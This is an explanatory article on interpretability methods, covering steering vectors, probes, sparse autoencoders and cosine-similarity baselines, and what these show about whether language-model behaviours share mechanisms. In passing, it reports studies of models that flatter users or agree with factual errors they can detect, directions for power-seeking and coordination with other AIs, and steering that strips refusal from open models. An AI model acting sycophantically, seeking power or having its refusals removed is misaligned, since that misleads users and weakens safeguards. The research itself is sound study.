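# What direction similarity, steering side effects and shared sparse features reveal about shared mechanisms in language models

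## What are learned directions, and what would it mean for two behaviours to share a mechanism?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to learn how the model produces its text. One common finding is a direction, which is an arrow in the space of activations associated with a concept or behaviour, such as refusing a request, telling the truth or flattering the user. Researchers often compare the directions for two behaviours to decide whether the behaviours have a common cause inside the model.

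A typical claim might be that honesty and refusal share a mechanism in a model because their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. A value of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, which looks high because two random directions in such a high-dimensional space nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

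If the claim were true, a developer who trains the model to be more honest would also be changing parts that refusal depends on, and might weaken refusal without meaning to. Someone who removes refusal from a freely downloadable model might also damage its honesty. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) report in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that methods that made a model more truthful also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. They attribute this to parts of the model that carry information about both truthfulness and refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compare two kinds of refusal, "I don't know" and "I won't help with that". They point out that improving one may improve the other, interfere with it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the two have in common.

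Whether a cosine of 0.5 supports the claim depends on what a direction is, and on what "share" means.

### The residual stream, attention heads and MLPs

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these adds its output to the vector it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At a given token, after layer ℓ, it is

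h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where e is the embedding, and a and m are the outputs of the attention parts and MLPs so far. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model that many of these experiments use, h has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts h into a score for every possible next token.

The attention part consists of many attention heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. A head multiplies the residual stream at each earlier token by one matrix to get a "value" vector, takes a weighted average of these vectors, multiplies the average by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current token. Other matrices set the weights, so which tokens a head takes information from is determined separately from what information it takes. An MLP passes the vector at each position through a layer of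 artificial neurons and adds the result at the same position, so it moves no information between tokens.

In Elhage and colleagues' account, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and the model would behave exactly as before, so researchers look for directions rather than single coordinates. They also describe each attention head as working in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write into parts of the stream that do not overlap. Information about two behaviours can therefore travel through the same layers, at the same token, without mixing.

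### Three ways to obtain a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on prompts that show a behaviour and on prompts that do not, records h at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀,  v = Δμ / ‖Δμ‖

Here μ₁ is the average activation with the behaviour and μ₀ the average without it. Dividing the difference by its length gives a unit vector, which keeps only the direction. For refusal, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) used 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. The two sets can also be matched more closely. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) needed only 64 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair built from the same template. For example, "When did the film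 *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes it answerable without changing the rest of the sentence.

Another recipe starts from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations without changing them. A linear probe assigns to each activation the probability p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the weights w and offset b that minimise the cross-entropy loss over labelled examples, with c = 1 for the behaviour and c = 0 for its absence:

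loss = −Σ [c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

The weight vector w is then the direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) learns w from 50 positive and 50 negative texts, then uses it to change the model's behaviour.

The two recipes can give different directions even on the same data. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a closed-form version of the probe, the Fisher discriminant w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference in class means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. The discriminant gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. Suppose the class means differ by 1 along each of two axes, while the variance within a class is 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The difference in means is then (1, 1) and the discriminant is proportional to (1, 1/9). Their cosine is about 0.78,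 though both are computed for the same concept. Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour, which lay nearer the difference in means.

The last recipe trains the vector itself. The researcher freezes the model's weights, adds an adjustable vector v to the residual stream and tunes v by gradient descent until the model writes the desired text. With a prompt x and a desired response y, the simplest objective is to minimise

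−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y; with h replaced by h + v)

This objective trains v to make each next token of the desired response as likely as possible. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, trained refusal vectors this way and also by preference optimisation. The second method uses pairs of responses that differ only in whether they express the concept, and tunes v until the model favours one over the other. Both methods train v only for its effect on the output, and neither requires it to relate to the activations that ordinary prompts produce.

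### Steering, ablation and sparse autoencoders

With a direction in hand, a researcher can intervene. Steering adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it. The size of α matters. Itai and colleagues tried strengths up to 32 on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and reported mainly on 16, which gave the largest change in behaviour with little collapse into broken text. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

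h ← h − (h·v)v

Here v must have length 1. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering adds the same amount for every prompt, possibly more than any real prompt would produce, so it tests how the model responds to an added component. Ablation removes only the component that was already there, which makes it a more direct test of whether the model was relying on that component, at least on the prompts tested.

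Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take a different route and begin without any behaviour in mind. As *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes them, they split a model's activations into sparse latent features, and their training rewards accurate reconstruction while holding down the number of features in use. In a common form, an encoder computes the latents as z = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

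ĥ = b′ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total size of the z's. There are usually many more latents than dimensions, but only a few are above zero on any given token. Each latent has an activation zᵢ, which measures how strongly it is on, and a decoder direction dᵢ in the residual stream. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or an apology. Each latent gets its description after training, based on the texts on which it is active. To study sycophancy (excessive agreement with or flattery of the user), *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* searched a public database of such descriptions for "sycophantic" and took the 50 best matches for each model.

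### Four things that two behaviours can share

Two behaviours might have something in common at several points between the prompt and the reply, and the word "shared" can refer to any of them.

Two behaviours may respond to the same cue in the input. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the word "kill" might make a model slightly more inclined to refuse and slightly more serious in tone. If one set of attention heads responds to the word for refusal and another set does so for tone, the two behaviours share only the cue. The model computes different things from it (how dangerous the request is, how serious the mood is), processes them in different places and produces different effects.

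Two behaviours may instead draw on the same internal variable, a quantity that the model computes from the prompt and uses later. Harmfulness appears to be one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting after the instruction. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made models refuse them. When the prompt was followed by a question about whether it could cause harm, the same steering changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". One variable thus seems to contribute to both a refusal and an affirmative reply. Prompts with different wording may also produce the same variable. A request for a phishing email and a request for help with poisoning someone share few words,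 yet a model may represent both as harmful. The later steps can differ between the two behaviours, since steering along the refusal direction produced refusals but generally left the answer about harm at "No".

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections sufficient to reproduce most of a given behaviour, and two behaviours may share a circuit. Elhage and colleagues describe "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The same heads could complete a surname in a novel and a variable name in a computer program, even though the cue, content and output differ.

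Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads in twelve open models by how much their output changed between contrasting prompts. Many of the top heads for agreeing with a user's factual error were also top heads for telling true statements from false ones. In the five models where Pandey tested agreement on matters of opinion, it used some of the same heads, but they wrote into a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness (absolute cosines below 0.14). Pandey concludes that sharing components and sharing directions are logically independent. Switching the heads off had only small and inconsistent effects on opinion agreement, so the behaviours share some heads but not a whole circuit. Different directions can also act through a common circuit. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another,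 yet circuit discovery on the steered models found largely interchangeable circuits.

Finally, two behaviours may be alike only in their output. A model should answer "No" to both "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is Lyon the capital of France?" The first answer requires arithmetic and the second geography, and they may have nothing in common except the final conversion into a word, which every behaviour uses. Such cases are harder to judge when the behaviours share a label, which can make a common cause seem obvious. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared two behaviours called sycophancy: agreeing with the user against the facts and praising the user. It found that the two were reliably separable in the activations, and concluded that a common behavioural label does not imply a common mechanism.

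The wording of a model's replies cannot establish whether two behaviours share a mechanism. A model asked for the phone number of a person who does not exist should say that it cannot provide one. It should say much the same when asked for the number of a real private individual, but for a different reason. To find out how much these two refusals have in common, Son and colleagues examined activations on 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable counterpart to each.

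Here, two behaviours share a mechanism if they depend on the same internal components when the model runs normally. A common circuit qualifies, as does a common variable if both behaviours use the components that compute it. A common cue or a similar output is not enough by itself. The definition is limited to normal operation because a strong enough intervention can make a behaviour depend on components it never otherwise uses.

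### Coupling

Developers often care more about whether changing one behaviour changes another than about which parts the two share. This causal link is called coupling. Behaviour A is coupled to behaviour B if changing the mechanism behind A changes B, which can happen even if changing the mechanism behind B doesn't change A.

Harmfulness and refusal are the clearest example. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, steering along the harmfulness direction changed both the model's judgement of harm and its refusals, whereas steering along the refusal direction mostly left the judgement unchanged. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a different method and reports the compatible result that harm and refusal have separate sets of latents, and that the harm latents causally affect the refusal latents.

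Steering towards one behaviour can even increase a second while steering towards the second decreases the first, so whether the two are coupled can have no single answer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about fifty behaviours changed the scores of 67 behaviours in three models. They call the steered behaviour the source and the measured one the target. A source's effect on itself is a self-effect, and its effect on any other behaviour is a cross-effect, or side effect. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

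Coupling between behaviours also varies in strength. Ong and colleagues had another model score each reply on a scale from 1 to 4. The median statistically significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strength, and the strongest in Gemma-3-4B were more than one point. A claim that two behaviours are coupled is therefore not very informative unless it includes the effect's direction and size.

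Two behaviours can also be coupled without sharing a mechanism, because one process can act on a later stage of another. Zhong and Li found that steering a model towards a compliant persona suppressed its refusals, and that this happened in late layers, after the model had computed the refusal signal. Conversely, if a single head writes information about two behaviours into orthogonal directions, removing one direction from its output may leave the other behaviour intact, although deleting the head would damage both. Whether two behaviours turn out to be coupled therefore depends partly on what the researcher changes.

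### Three inferences from measurements to mechanisms

Researchers seldom observe a shared mechanism directly. They measure something easier and infer the mechanism from it, mostly in one of three ways.

The inference from angle, used in the claim about honesty and refusal, is that two behaviours share machinery because their directions have a high cosine similarity. In six models, Son and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 between the directions for "don't know" refusals and safety refusals, at the layer where the two were most similar. They read this as evidence of a common refusal direction.

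Others argue that two behaviours are linked inside the model if steering one changes the other. Itai and colleagues extracted separate directions for declining to answer because a question is ambiguous, because the model lacks the knowledge, and because the request is harmful. Steering along any one of them also changed how often the model declined for the other reasons. They inferred that the directions share a component, and checked this by measuring the cosines between them.

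The inference from shared latents is that two behaviours use the same features if the same sparse autoencoder latents are active in both. Pandey compared the 100 latents most associated with sycophancy and the 100 most associated with factual lying, and found between 21 and 41 in common, depending on model and layer, which is 34 to 269 times as many as expected by chance. Pandey also uses the other kinds of evidence to argue for a common circuit, reporting cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between the two behaviours' directions and experiments in which removing the direction for one behaviour changed the other.

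All three inferences also have a negative form, in which a low cosine, a missing side effect or a small overlap of latents counts as evidence that two behaviours are separate. Pandey notes that earlier studies of sycophancy and truthfulness found only limited overlap between directions, and that readers took this to mean the mechanisms were distinct.

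## What does the angle between two directions measure?

A cosine of 0.5 between the directions for honesty and refusal is high only relative to the cosine expected between unrelated directions. This baseline is easy to derive for random directions, but the directions that researchers extract from language models are far from random.

### The chance level

Take two unit vectors u and v in d dimensions, where v points in a random direction. Rotating the space does not change the angle between them, so one can rotate it until u lies along the first axis. The cosine u·v is then simply v₁, the first coordinate of v. Because v has length 1,

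v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d² = 1

The squared coordinates of a random unit vector v in d dimensions sum to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The distribution of the coordinate v₁ is symmetric around 0, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√d. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox et al., 2026) uses this baseline in studying directions that make a model more likely to mention, in its written reasoning, a hint in the prompt. The models have between 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020. The paper treats a cosine beyond ±0.05 as well outside chance. By that standard, a cosine of 0.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

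The trouble is that activations do not fill the space evenly. They vary a great deal along some axes and hardly at all along others, and a direction computed from activations tends to lie along the axes with high variance. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal axes. If two directions are random draws with these variances, their cosine has a typical size of about 1/√D, where

D = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

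D is the effective dimension, or participation ratio. It equals d when all the variances are the same, and k when k axes share all the variance equally. An effective dimension of 50 gives a chance level of 0.14, nine times the level for 4,096 dimensions.

For directions that stand for behaviours, the effective dimension can be lower still. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write about two million short stories in matched pairs, with one story showing a concept and the other its opposite, such as warmth and coldness. They computed difference-in-means directions for 1,036 such pairs of concepts. In Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, the 1,036 unit vectors at layer 25 had an effective dimension of 10.3. For a set of unit vectors, 1/D is exactly the average squared cosine over all pairs, so a typical cosine between two of these concepts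 is about 0.31 in size. That is twenty times the random baseline, for concepts that nobody matched for similarity. (All of them are relevant to AI safety, so they probably have more in common than a random list would.)

Much of this overlap comes from one axis that runs roughly from good to bad and accounts for 23 to 25 per cent of the vectors' total squared length in each of three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for earning rather than breaking trust has a cosine of 0.90 with this axis, and the direction for collaboration rather than sabotage has a cosine of 0.87. Given those two values, the cosine between the trust and collaboration directions must be at least 0.57. A cosine of 0.57 would not by itself be evidence of a special link between trust and collaboration, because the model representing both as good is enough to explain it.

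It is therefore better to compare a cosine with those between other behaviours, measured in the same model, at the same layer and with the same recipe. The direction for warmth in Qwen3-8B has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 concepts, but 0.943 with the direction for empathy. Scherbakov and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to group the concepts into families. The average cosine was 0.76 within a family about cooperation and compromise, 0.49 within one about control and dominance, and about 0.07 within random sets of the same size. On this scale, one would expect two loosely related concepts to have a cosine of 0.5.

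### Which inner product?

The ordinary dot product gives every coordinate the same weight. A more general inner product has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that sets the weights, and it has its own cosine:

cos_M(u, v) = uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv)

When M is the identity matrix, this is the usual Euclidean cosine. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measurements by the changes of coordinates that leave them unchanged. Euclidean cosines stay the same under rotation and uniform scaling, so they do not depend on which rotation of the residual stream is used. Stretching one axis more than another can change them, so a researcher who reports a cosine implicitly assumes that the existing scale of each axis is meaningful.

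One alternative is whitening, which uses M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This rescales the space so that activations vary equally in all directions, then takes the ordinary cosine. It stops a few high-variance axes from dominating the result.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) derives another alternative from the model's last step. The score of a token y is λ·γ(y), where λ is the final vector the model computes from the text so far and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the transposed inverse of A leaves all the scores unchanged. Training depends on these vectors only through the scores, so it cannot single out one inner product as correct.

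Park and colleagues therefore add the principle that causally separable concepts should be orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed, as a word's language and gender can ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are independent. These conditions rule out most inner products but leave d free parameters. They take the simplest remaining choice, M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, and call it the causal inner product. Under it, most pairs among 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B were nearly orthogonal, with exceptions that mostly make sense, such as different verb forms.

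That formula is for directions in the space of unembedding vectors. Directions that are added to λ transform the opposite way, and for them the matching matrix is Cov(γ) itself. Adding u to λ changes the score of token y by u·γ(y), so the causal cosine of u and v is the correlation, over the whole vocabulary, between the score changes from adding u and those from adding v. This holds only at the end of the model, but researchers usually take behaviour directions from middle layers, whose activations Park and colleagues explicitly leave to future work.

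The choice can reverse a conclusion. For example, suppose u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), and both the activations and the unembedding vectors have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the axes.

| Inner product | M | Cosine of u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | identity | 0 |
| Whitened | diagonal, ¼ and 1 | −0.6 |
| Causal, for directions added to λ | diagonal, 4 and 1 | 0.6 |

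For the whitened row, uᵀMv = ¼ − 1 = −¾ and each vector has squared length 1¼, so the cosine is −0.6. The same two vectors are orthogonal, opposed or aligned depending on M.

Some writers dispute that near-orthogonality under a special inner product is evidence about concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observe occurs practically everywhere, including where it should not. Yao and colleagues cite a similar argument by Golechha and colleagues, that high dimension produces near-orthogonality anyway and that whitening can induce it. Whitening evens out the variances, which raises the effective dimension towards d. This lowers the chance level and pushes most cosines towards 0. A low cosine after whitening is therefore weak evidence that two behaviours are separate, but a high one is harder to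 dismiss. In practice, whitening is not reliably more informative either, since it improved the prediction of side effects in only two of the three models Ong and colleagues tested.

Comparing a probe's weights with a difference in means raises a different problem. Both are lists of d numbers, but they respond differently to a change of scale. If the difference in means is v = (1, 1) and the probe weights are w = (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Measuring the first coordinate in units half as large changes v to (2, 1) and w to (½, 1), because the probe must give the same output as before. Their cosine is now 0.8, although the model and the probe's predictions have not changed. Yao and colleagues conclude that such a comparison can be meaningful, but only after the researcher chooses a geometry. Some of the gap that Sadeghi and Becker found between directions for detecting a concept and directions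 for changing it could depend on this choice.

### Estimation noise

A researcher never has the true direction, only an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Write the estimate as u + ε, where u has length 1 and the error ε has an average squared length of s². In thousands of dimensions, ε is usually almost orthogonal both to u and to the error in an independent estimate. Two independent estimates of the same direction then have a dot product of about 1 and squared lengths of about 1 + s², so their cosine is

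r_u = 1 / (1 + s²)

Call this the self-agreement of the direction. The same reasoning applies to two different directions u and v, whose errors lengthen the vectors without adding to the dot product:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_u × r_v)

Noise therefore pulls cosines towards 0. Dividing the observed cosine by √(r_u × r_v), where r_u and r_v are the two directions' self-agreements, corrects for this. If the observed cosine is 0.48 and each direction has a self-agreement of 0.64, the corrected cosine is 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75. Without the correction, a researcher with few prompts could easily mistake two closely related directions for separate ones.

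The usual way to measure self-agreement is to split the prompts into two random halves and compute a direction from each. Half the prompts give a noisier direction than the full set, so a cosine of r between the halves implies a self-agreement of 2r/(1 + r) for the full set. If the 0.64 in the example came from halves and the 0.48 from full sets, the self-agreement should be 0.78, and the corrected cosine falls to 0.62. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent. If both directions use the same neutral prompts as a baseline, an error in the baseline enters both and raises their cosine. So does any component that shared prompts add to both directions, whether intended or not.

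When self-agreement is low, the corrected value is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues applied the formula to correlations between steering effects, which noise weakens in the same way. In one comparison, the correlation was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across random splits. The corrected value was compatible with a perfect correlation of 1, but they warn that this estimate is imprecise.

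Scherbakov and colleagues show that a direction needs more examples to be stable than to classify well. With 8 stories for each side of a concept, the direction correctly ranked 81 to 93 per cent of pairs of new stories, one from each side, depending on the model. But two directions from separate sets of 8 stories a side had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories a side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, as the noise model predicts from the figures for 8. If two concepts had a true cosine of 0.9, directions from 8 stories a side would have a measured cosine of about 0.4.

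They split each concept's full set of 1,000 stories a side into halves and computed a direction from each half. The two directions had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. They then used the halves to test whether close neighbours such as warmth and empathy were one direction measured twice. For each concept, they estimated how closely its direction would match itself if measured again with a full set of stories, and compared that with its cosine to the nearest other concept. They computed the cosine between concepts from opposite halves, so that noise from shared stories could not inflate it. Every concept's distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so even a cosine of 0.943 reflected a real difference.

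Comparing directions from random halves of a data set cannot reveal errors caused by peculiarities of the whole data set, because both halves share them. Two different language models had written the stories, and directions from one model's stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87 with directions from the other's, although directions from each model's stories classified the other's almost perfectly. So a self-agreement of 0.99 within one data set is not a good reason to trust the second decimal of a cosine.

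### Dependence on the layer

The directions for two behaviours have a separate cosine at each layer of a model. A difference in means at layer ℓ is a running total, like the residual stream. It starts with the difference between the mean embeddings, and each attention sublayer and MLP adds the difference between its own mean outputs. Scherbakov and colleagues broke their directions down this way in Qwen3-8B and found that the MLPs in blocks 8 to 21 typically wrote against the direction accumulated so far, while those from block 22 onwards reinforced it. Some layers can therefore partly cancel a direction, and later ones can build it up again. If this happens differently for two behaviours, the angle between their directions changes.

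Nguyen and colleagues report an extreme case in Gemma-3-4B, where the directions for mentioning two kinds of hint pointed in roughly opposite ways in one comparison and roughly the same way in another. One hint was a piece of grading code that contained the answer, and the other was a message that said the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and then gave the answer. When each direction came from the layer where a probe had performed best (33 and 15), their cosine was −0.84. When both came from layer 17, it was 0.91. The layer may not explain the whole change, because the directions at layer 17 came from replies that followed a template and the others came from the model's own replies.

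Researchers disagree about whether directions from different layers can be compared. Nguyen and colleagues argue that they can, because layers add to a common stream. Yao and colleagues object that two spaces aren't the same just because they have the same number of dimensions, and ask for an explicit map from one layer to the other. Results from Gemma-3-12B partly support both views. Directions for three kinds of hint, from layers 12, 15 and 41, had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, which would be unlikely if the layers had nothing in common. But the direction for a fourth kind, from layer 7, was not aligned with any of them. So a high cosine between layers is informative, but a low one could just mean that the model represents the same thing differently at another depth.

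The lengths of the vectors also change between layers, and cosine similarity doesn't measure length. In *ORBIT*, a method for steering several traits at once, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured difference-in-means vectors for personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B. The longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14, and the trait with the longest vector varied between layers. The cosine between two traits' vectors can therefore stay the same while one vector becomes a much larger part of the activation than the other.

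Because researchers can choose which layer to report, they may also select one with an unusually high cosine. Son and colleagues' cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between two kinds of refusal come from the layer where the two were most similar. The highest of about thirty values will usually be higher than a typical one, even if nothing special happens at that layer. Plotting the cosine for all layers, or choosing the layer beforehand, would be safer.

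### Do individual examples agree with their average?

A direction can be free of noise and still describe the examples it was computed from badly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined this in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that does not, and the steering vector is the average difference in activation between the two. Braun measured the cosine between each individual difference and this average, and found that steering was more reliable where the cosines were higher. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours do not correspond to one direction, so any single vector approximates them poorly.

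This agreement with the average is higher than the agreement between individual examples. If all the differences have length 1 and their average has length m, the mean cosine between an example and the average is m, but the mean cosine between two examples is about m². With an agreement of 0.4 with the average, two examples of the same behaviour have a cosine of only about 0.16 on average. Adding prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't make the examples more alike.

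Averaging also makes a cosine between two behaviours ambiguous. Suppose that half the examples of one behaviour point along (1, 0, 0) and half along (0, 1, 0), while the examples of another are split evenly between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The averages point along (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.5. The cosine would also be 0.5 if each behaviour's examples all pointed in a single direction and the two directions were 60 degrees apart. In the first case, the behaviours coincide on some prompts and are unrelated on the rest, which might well reflect a common mechanism that only some prompts engage. In the second, they overlap partially on every prompt. A researcher has to look at the individual differences to tell the two cases apart.

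Ghasemi and colleagues keep some of this information by giving each trait a plane instead of a line. One axis of the plane is the average difference, and the other is the main direction in which the individual differences vary, after removing its overlap with the average. One can then compare two planes by their principal angles, the first of which is the smallest angle between any line in one plane and any line in the other. Two planes can share a line even when their average directions are orthogonal, and comparing only the averages would miss that shared line.

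The hint experiments show that two directions with the same label can differ greatly, and that steering with one can have opposite effects on different questions. Nguyen and colleagues built two difference-in-means directions for mentioning the same hint, a Stanford professor's supposed opinion about the answer. They built one from the model's own replies and the other from templates. At the same layer, the cosine between the two was 0.80 in Gemma-3-12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5-9B. In the two smaller models, the cosine with another behaviour's direction could therefore depend heavily on which version one used. On one set of difficult science questions, steering Gemma-3-12B with the direction from its own replies made it start mentioning the hint in 22 per cent of cases and stop mentioning it in 16 per cent.

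### What a well-measured cosine establishes

Suppose a researcher has enough prompts, a sensible comparison group and a layer fixed in advance, and the cosine between the honesty direction u and the refusal direction v is still c = 0.5. Then the average difference between honest and dishonest prompts has a component along the refusal direction that is half as long as u and accounts for c², or a quarter, of u's squared length.

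The cosine c determines some effects at that layer exactly. Steering with strength α along v changes the reading along u by αc, so with c = 0.5, a strength of 8 shifts it by 4. Ablating v turns u into u − cv, whose reading along u is 1 − c² = 0.75. Any later component that reads the stream along u will therefore receive a smaller difference between honest and dishonest prompts, whichever heads and MLPs produced that difference. For Son and colleagues' two kinds of refusal, c is between 0.70 and 0.79, which gives a reading of 0.38 to 0.51, so ablating one direction would remove about half or more of the average signal along the other. The Euclidean cosine is the right one for these calculations because both interventions use the ordinary dot product, even if alternatives are better for comparing concepts. The interventions also use the estimated directions, including their noise, so the calculations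 need the observed cosine rather than the corrected one.

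## Can shared prompts make unrelated directions look alike?

A well-measured cosine shows how much two average differences overlap, but not what produces the overlap. One possible source is the prompts. Suppose that a is the part of a measured honesty direction that concerns honesty, b is the part of a measured refusal direction that concerns refusal, and the two sets of prompts also differ in some third way that adds the same vector c to both. The researcher then measures a + c and b + c. If a, b and c are orthogonal to one another, only c·c remains in the dot product, so

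cos = |c|² / √((|a|² + |c|²)(|b|² + |c|²))

When all three vectors have length 1, as in the example of honesty and refusal, the cosine is 0.5. If c has length 2 instead, the cosine rises to 0.8. In both cases a and b are orthogonal, so the behaviours have nothing in common.

Differences between prompts can also hide a real link. If two behaviours have the same direction, but each set of prompts adds its own unrelated vector of the same length as the shared one, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.5. Collecting more prompts of the same kind does not help, because the added vectors come from real differences between the prompts rather than noise.

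### What the prompts can have in common

A difference in means cancels whatever both halves of a contrast share. If the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) precedes every honest and every dishonest example, it adds little to the honesty direction. A property contributes to c only if it differs between the halves in the same way for both behaviours. The table gives invented examples for two contrasts, one between honest and dishonest replies and the other between refusing and complying ones.

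| Property | How it could enter both directions |
|---|---|
| Template | Honest and refusing examples use a multiple-choice format, and the others are open questions |
| System prompt | "You are a responsible assistant" precedes only the honest and the refusing examples |
| Tone | Honest and refusing replies are more formal than their opposites |
| Length | Admitting ignorance takes fewer words than inventing an answer, and refusing takes fewer than complying |
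| Topic | Medical questions are more common among the honest and the refusing examples |
| Token position | The researcher records honest and refusing examples at a full stop and the others mid-sentence |

The model's answer can also be part of c. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that had to label one sentence as entailing or contradicting another. When they failed on a contradiction, they nearly always answered "entailment", so successes and failures differed mostly in the label. Steering with a vector built from this difference can override the label. With one version of the vector, accuracy on entailment fell to 44.2 per cent. The direction for any other skill whose successes came with the same label would contain the same component.

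Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, guard against a similar problem in multiple-choice questions by randomly assigning the answer that matches the behaviour to A or B. We can also use their data to check whether the question format makes directions look alike. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs had a cosine of 0.87, while those for seeking wealth and for short-sightedness had a cosine of only 0.03. All four data sets used the same format, so if the format had contributed a large c, both cosines would have been high. The format is therefore a poor explanation for the 0.87, but some other property of the power and coordination questions could still explain it.

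### One baseline for several behaviours

Researchers often subtract the same neutral mean from the activations for several behaviours. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), for example, subtracts the average activation for 100 assorted words from the activation for each concept. This removes a large component that all activations share, which would otherwise push every cosine towards 1, but it also makes the baseline part of every direction.

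Let p and q be the mean activations for two behaviours and m the neutral mean, all measured from a common centre. Suppose that the three are unrelated and equally spread, so that each has an expected squared length of s². Then

(p − m)·(q − m) = p·q − p·m − m·q + m·m ≈ s²

Each difference has a squared length of about 2s², so the expected cosine is about 0.5. This is the earlier formula with c = −m. If the neutral mean lies closer to the centre, with a squared length of s²/4, the expected cosine is 0.2. If its squared length is 4s², the expected cosine is 0.8.

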